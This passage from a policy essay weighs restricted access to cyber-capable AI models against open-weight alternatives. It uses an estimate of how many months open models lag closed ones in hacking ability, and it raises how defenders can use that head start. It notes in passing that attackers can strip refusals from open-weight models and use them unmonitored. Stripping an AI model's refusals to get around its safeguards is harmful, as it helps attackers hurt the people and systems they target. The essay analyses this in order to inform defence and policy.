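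This resolves much of the complaint from established security firms, because they can apply before they need access. It helps a small company less if the company has never heard of Daybreak and discovers an intruder on a weekend. Such a company needs help within hours, and it may not want to send stolen passwords and private logs to an outside company that will keep them for 30 days. Running an open-weight model on its own computers avoids both the wait for access and the need to share data. Developers could shorten the wait by approving emergency response teams in advance, so that a victim can call someone who already has access.

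The objection is weaker as an argument for removing the restrictions altogether. Hugging Face needed help understanding an attack, and a developer can allow that without letting every customer build new attacks. But the same request can serve either purpose, so any filter strict enough to stop most attackers will also stop some defenders.

### How long the head start lasts

In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber ability. If that gap holds, an open-weight model with roughly the hacking ability Astra had in September 2026 should appear between January and April 2027. Attackers could then remove its refusals and use it without anyone monitoring them.

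Restriction therefore helps only if defenders use the time well. GPT-6 Cyber reached its first approved customers on 5 November, about two months after Astra's release. By AISI's estimate, that left them two to five months to find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable open-weight model. Mozilla has released fixes for many of the 81 Firefox flaws, but these protect only users who install them.

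The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Developers of open-weight models may progress faster by training on closed models' answers, which is one reason Anthropic filters for this practice. Or they may start withholding their most capable models, as Z.AI temporarily did with GLM-5.3. A gap measured on one set of tests also may not hold for the kind of attack that matters most.

The gap can be even shorter within a single company. Anthropic reports that its ordinary commercial model Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on a hacking test with its safeguards off, while the restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%. As ordinary models catch up with restricted ones, developers have to put filters on more of their products. Anthropic already requires security teams to apply for access to advanced cyber abilities on Opus 5.5 and the smaller Sonnet 5.5.

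A head start of a few months may help defenders a lot in cybersecurity, where a developer can sometimes fix a flaw in days. It helps less in biology, where vaccines and treatments take much longer to develop. AISI's estimate covers only cyber ability, so the head start in biology may be longer.
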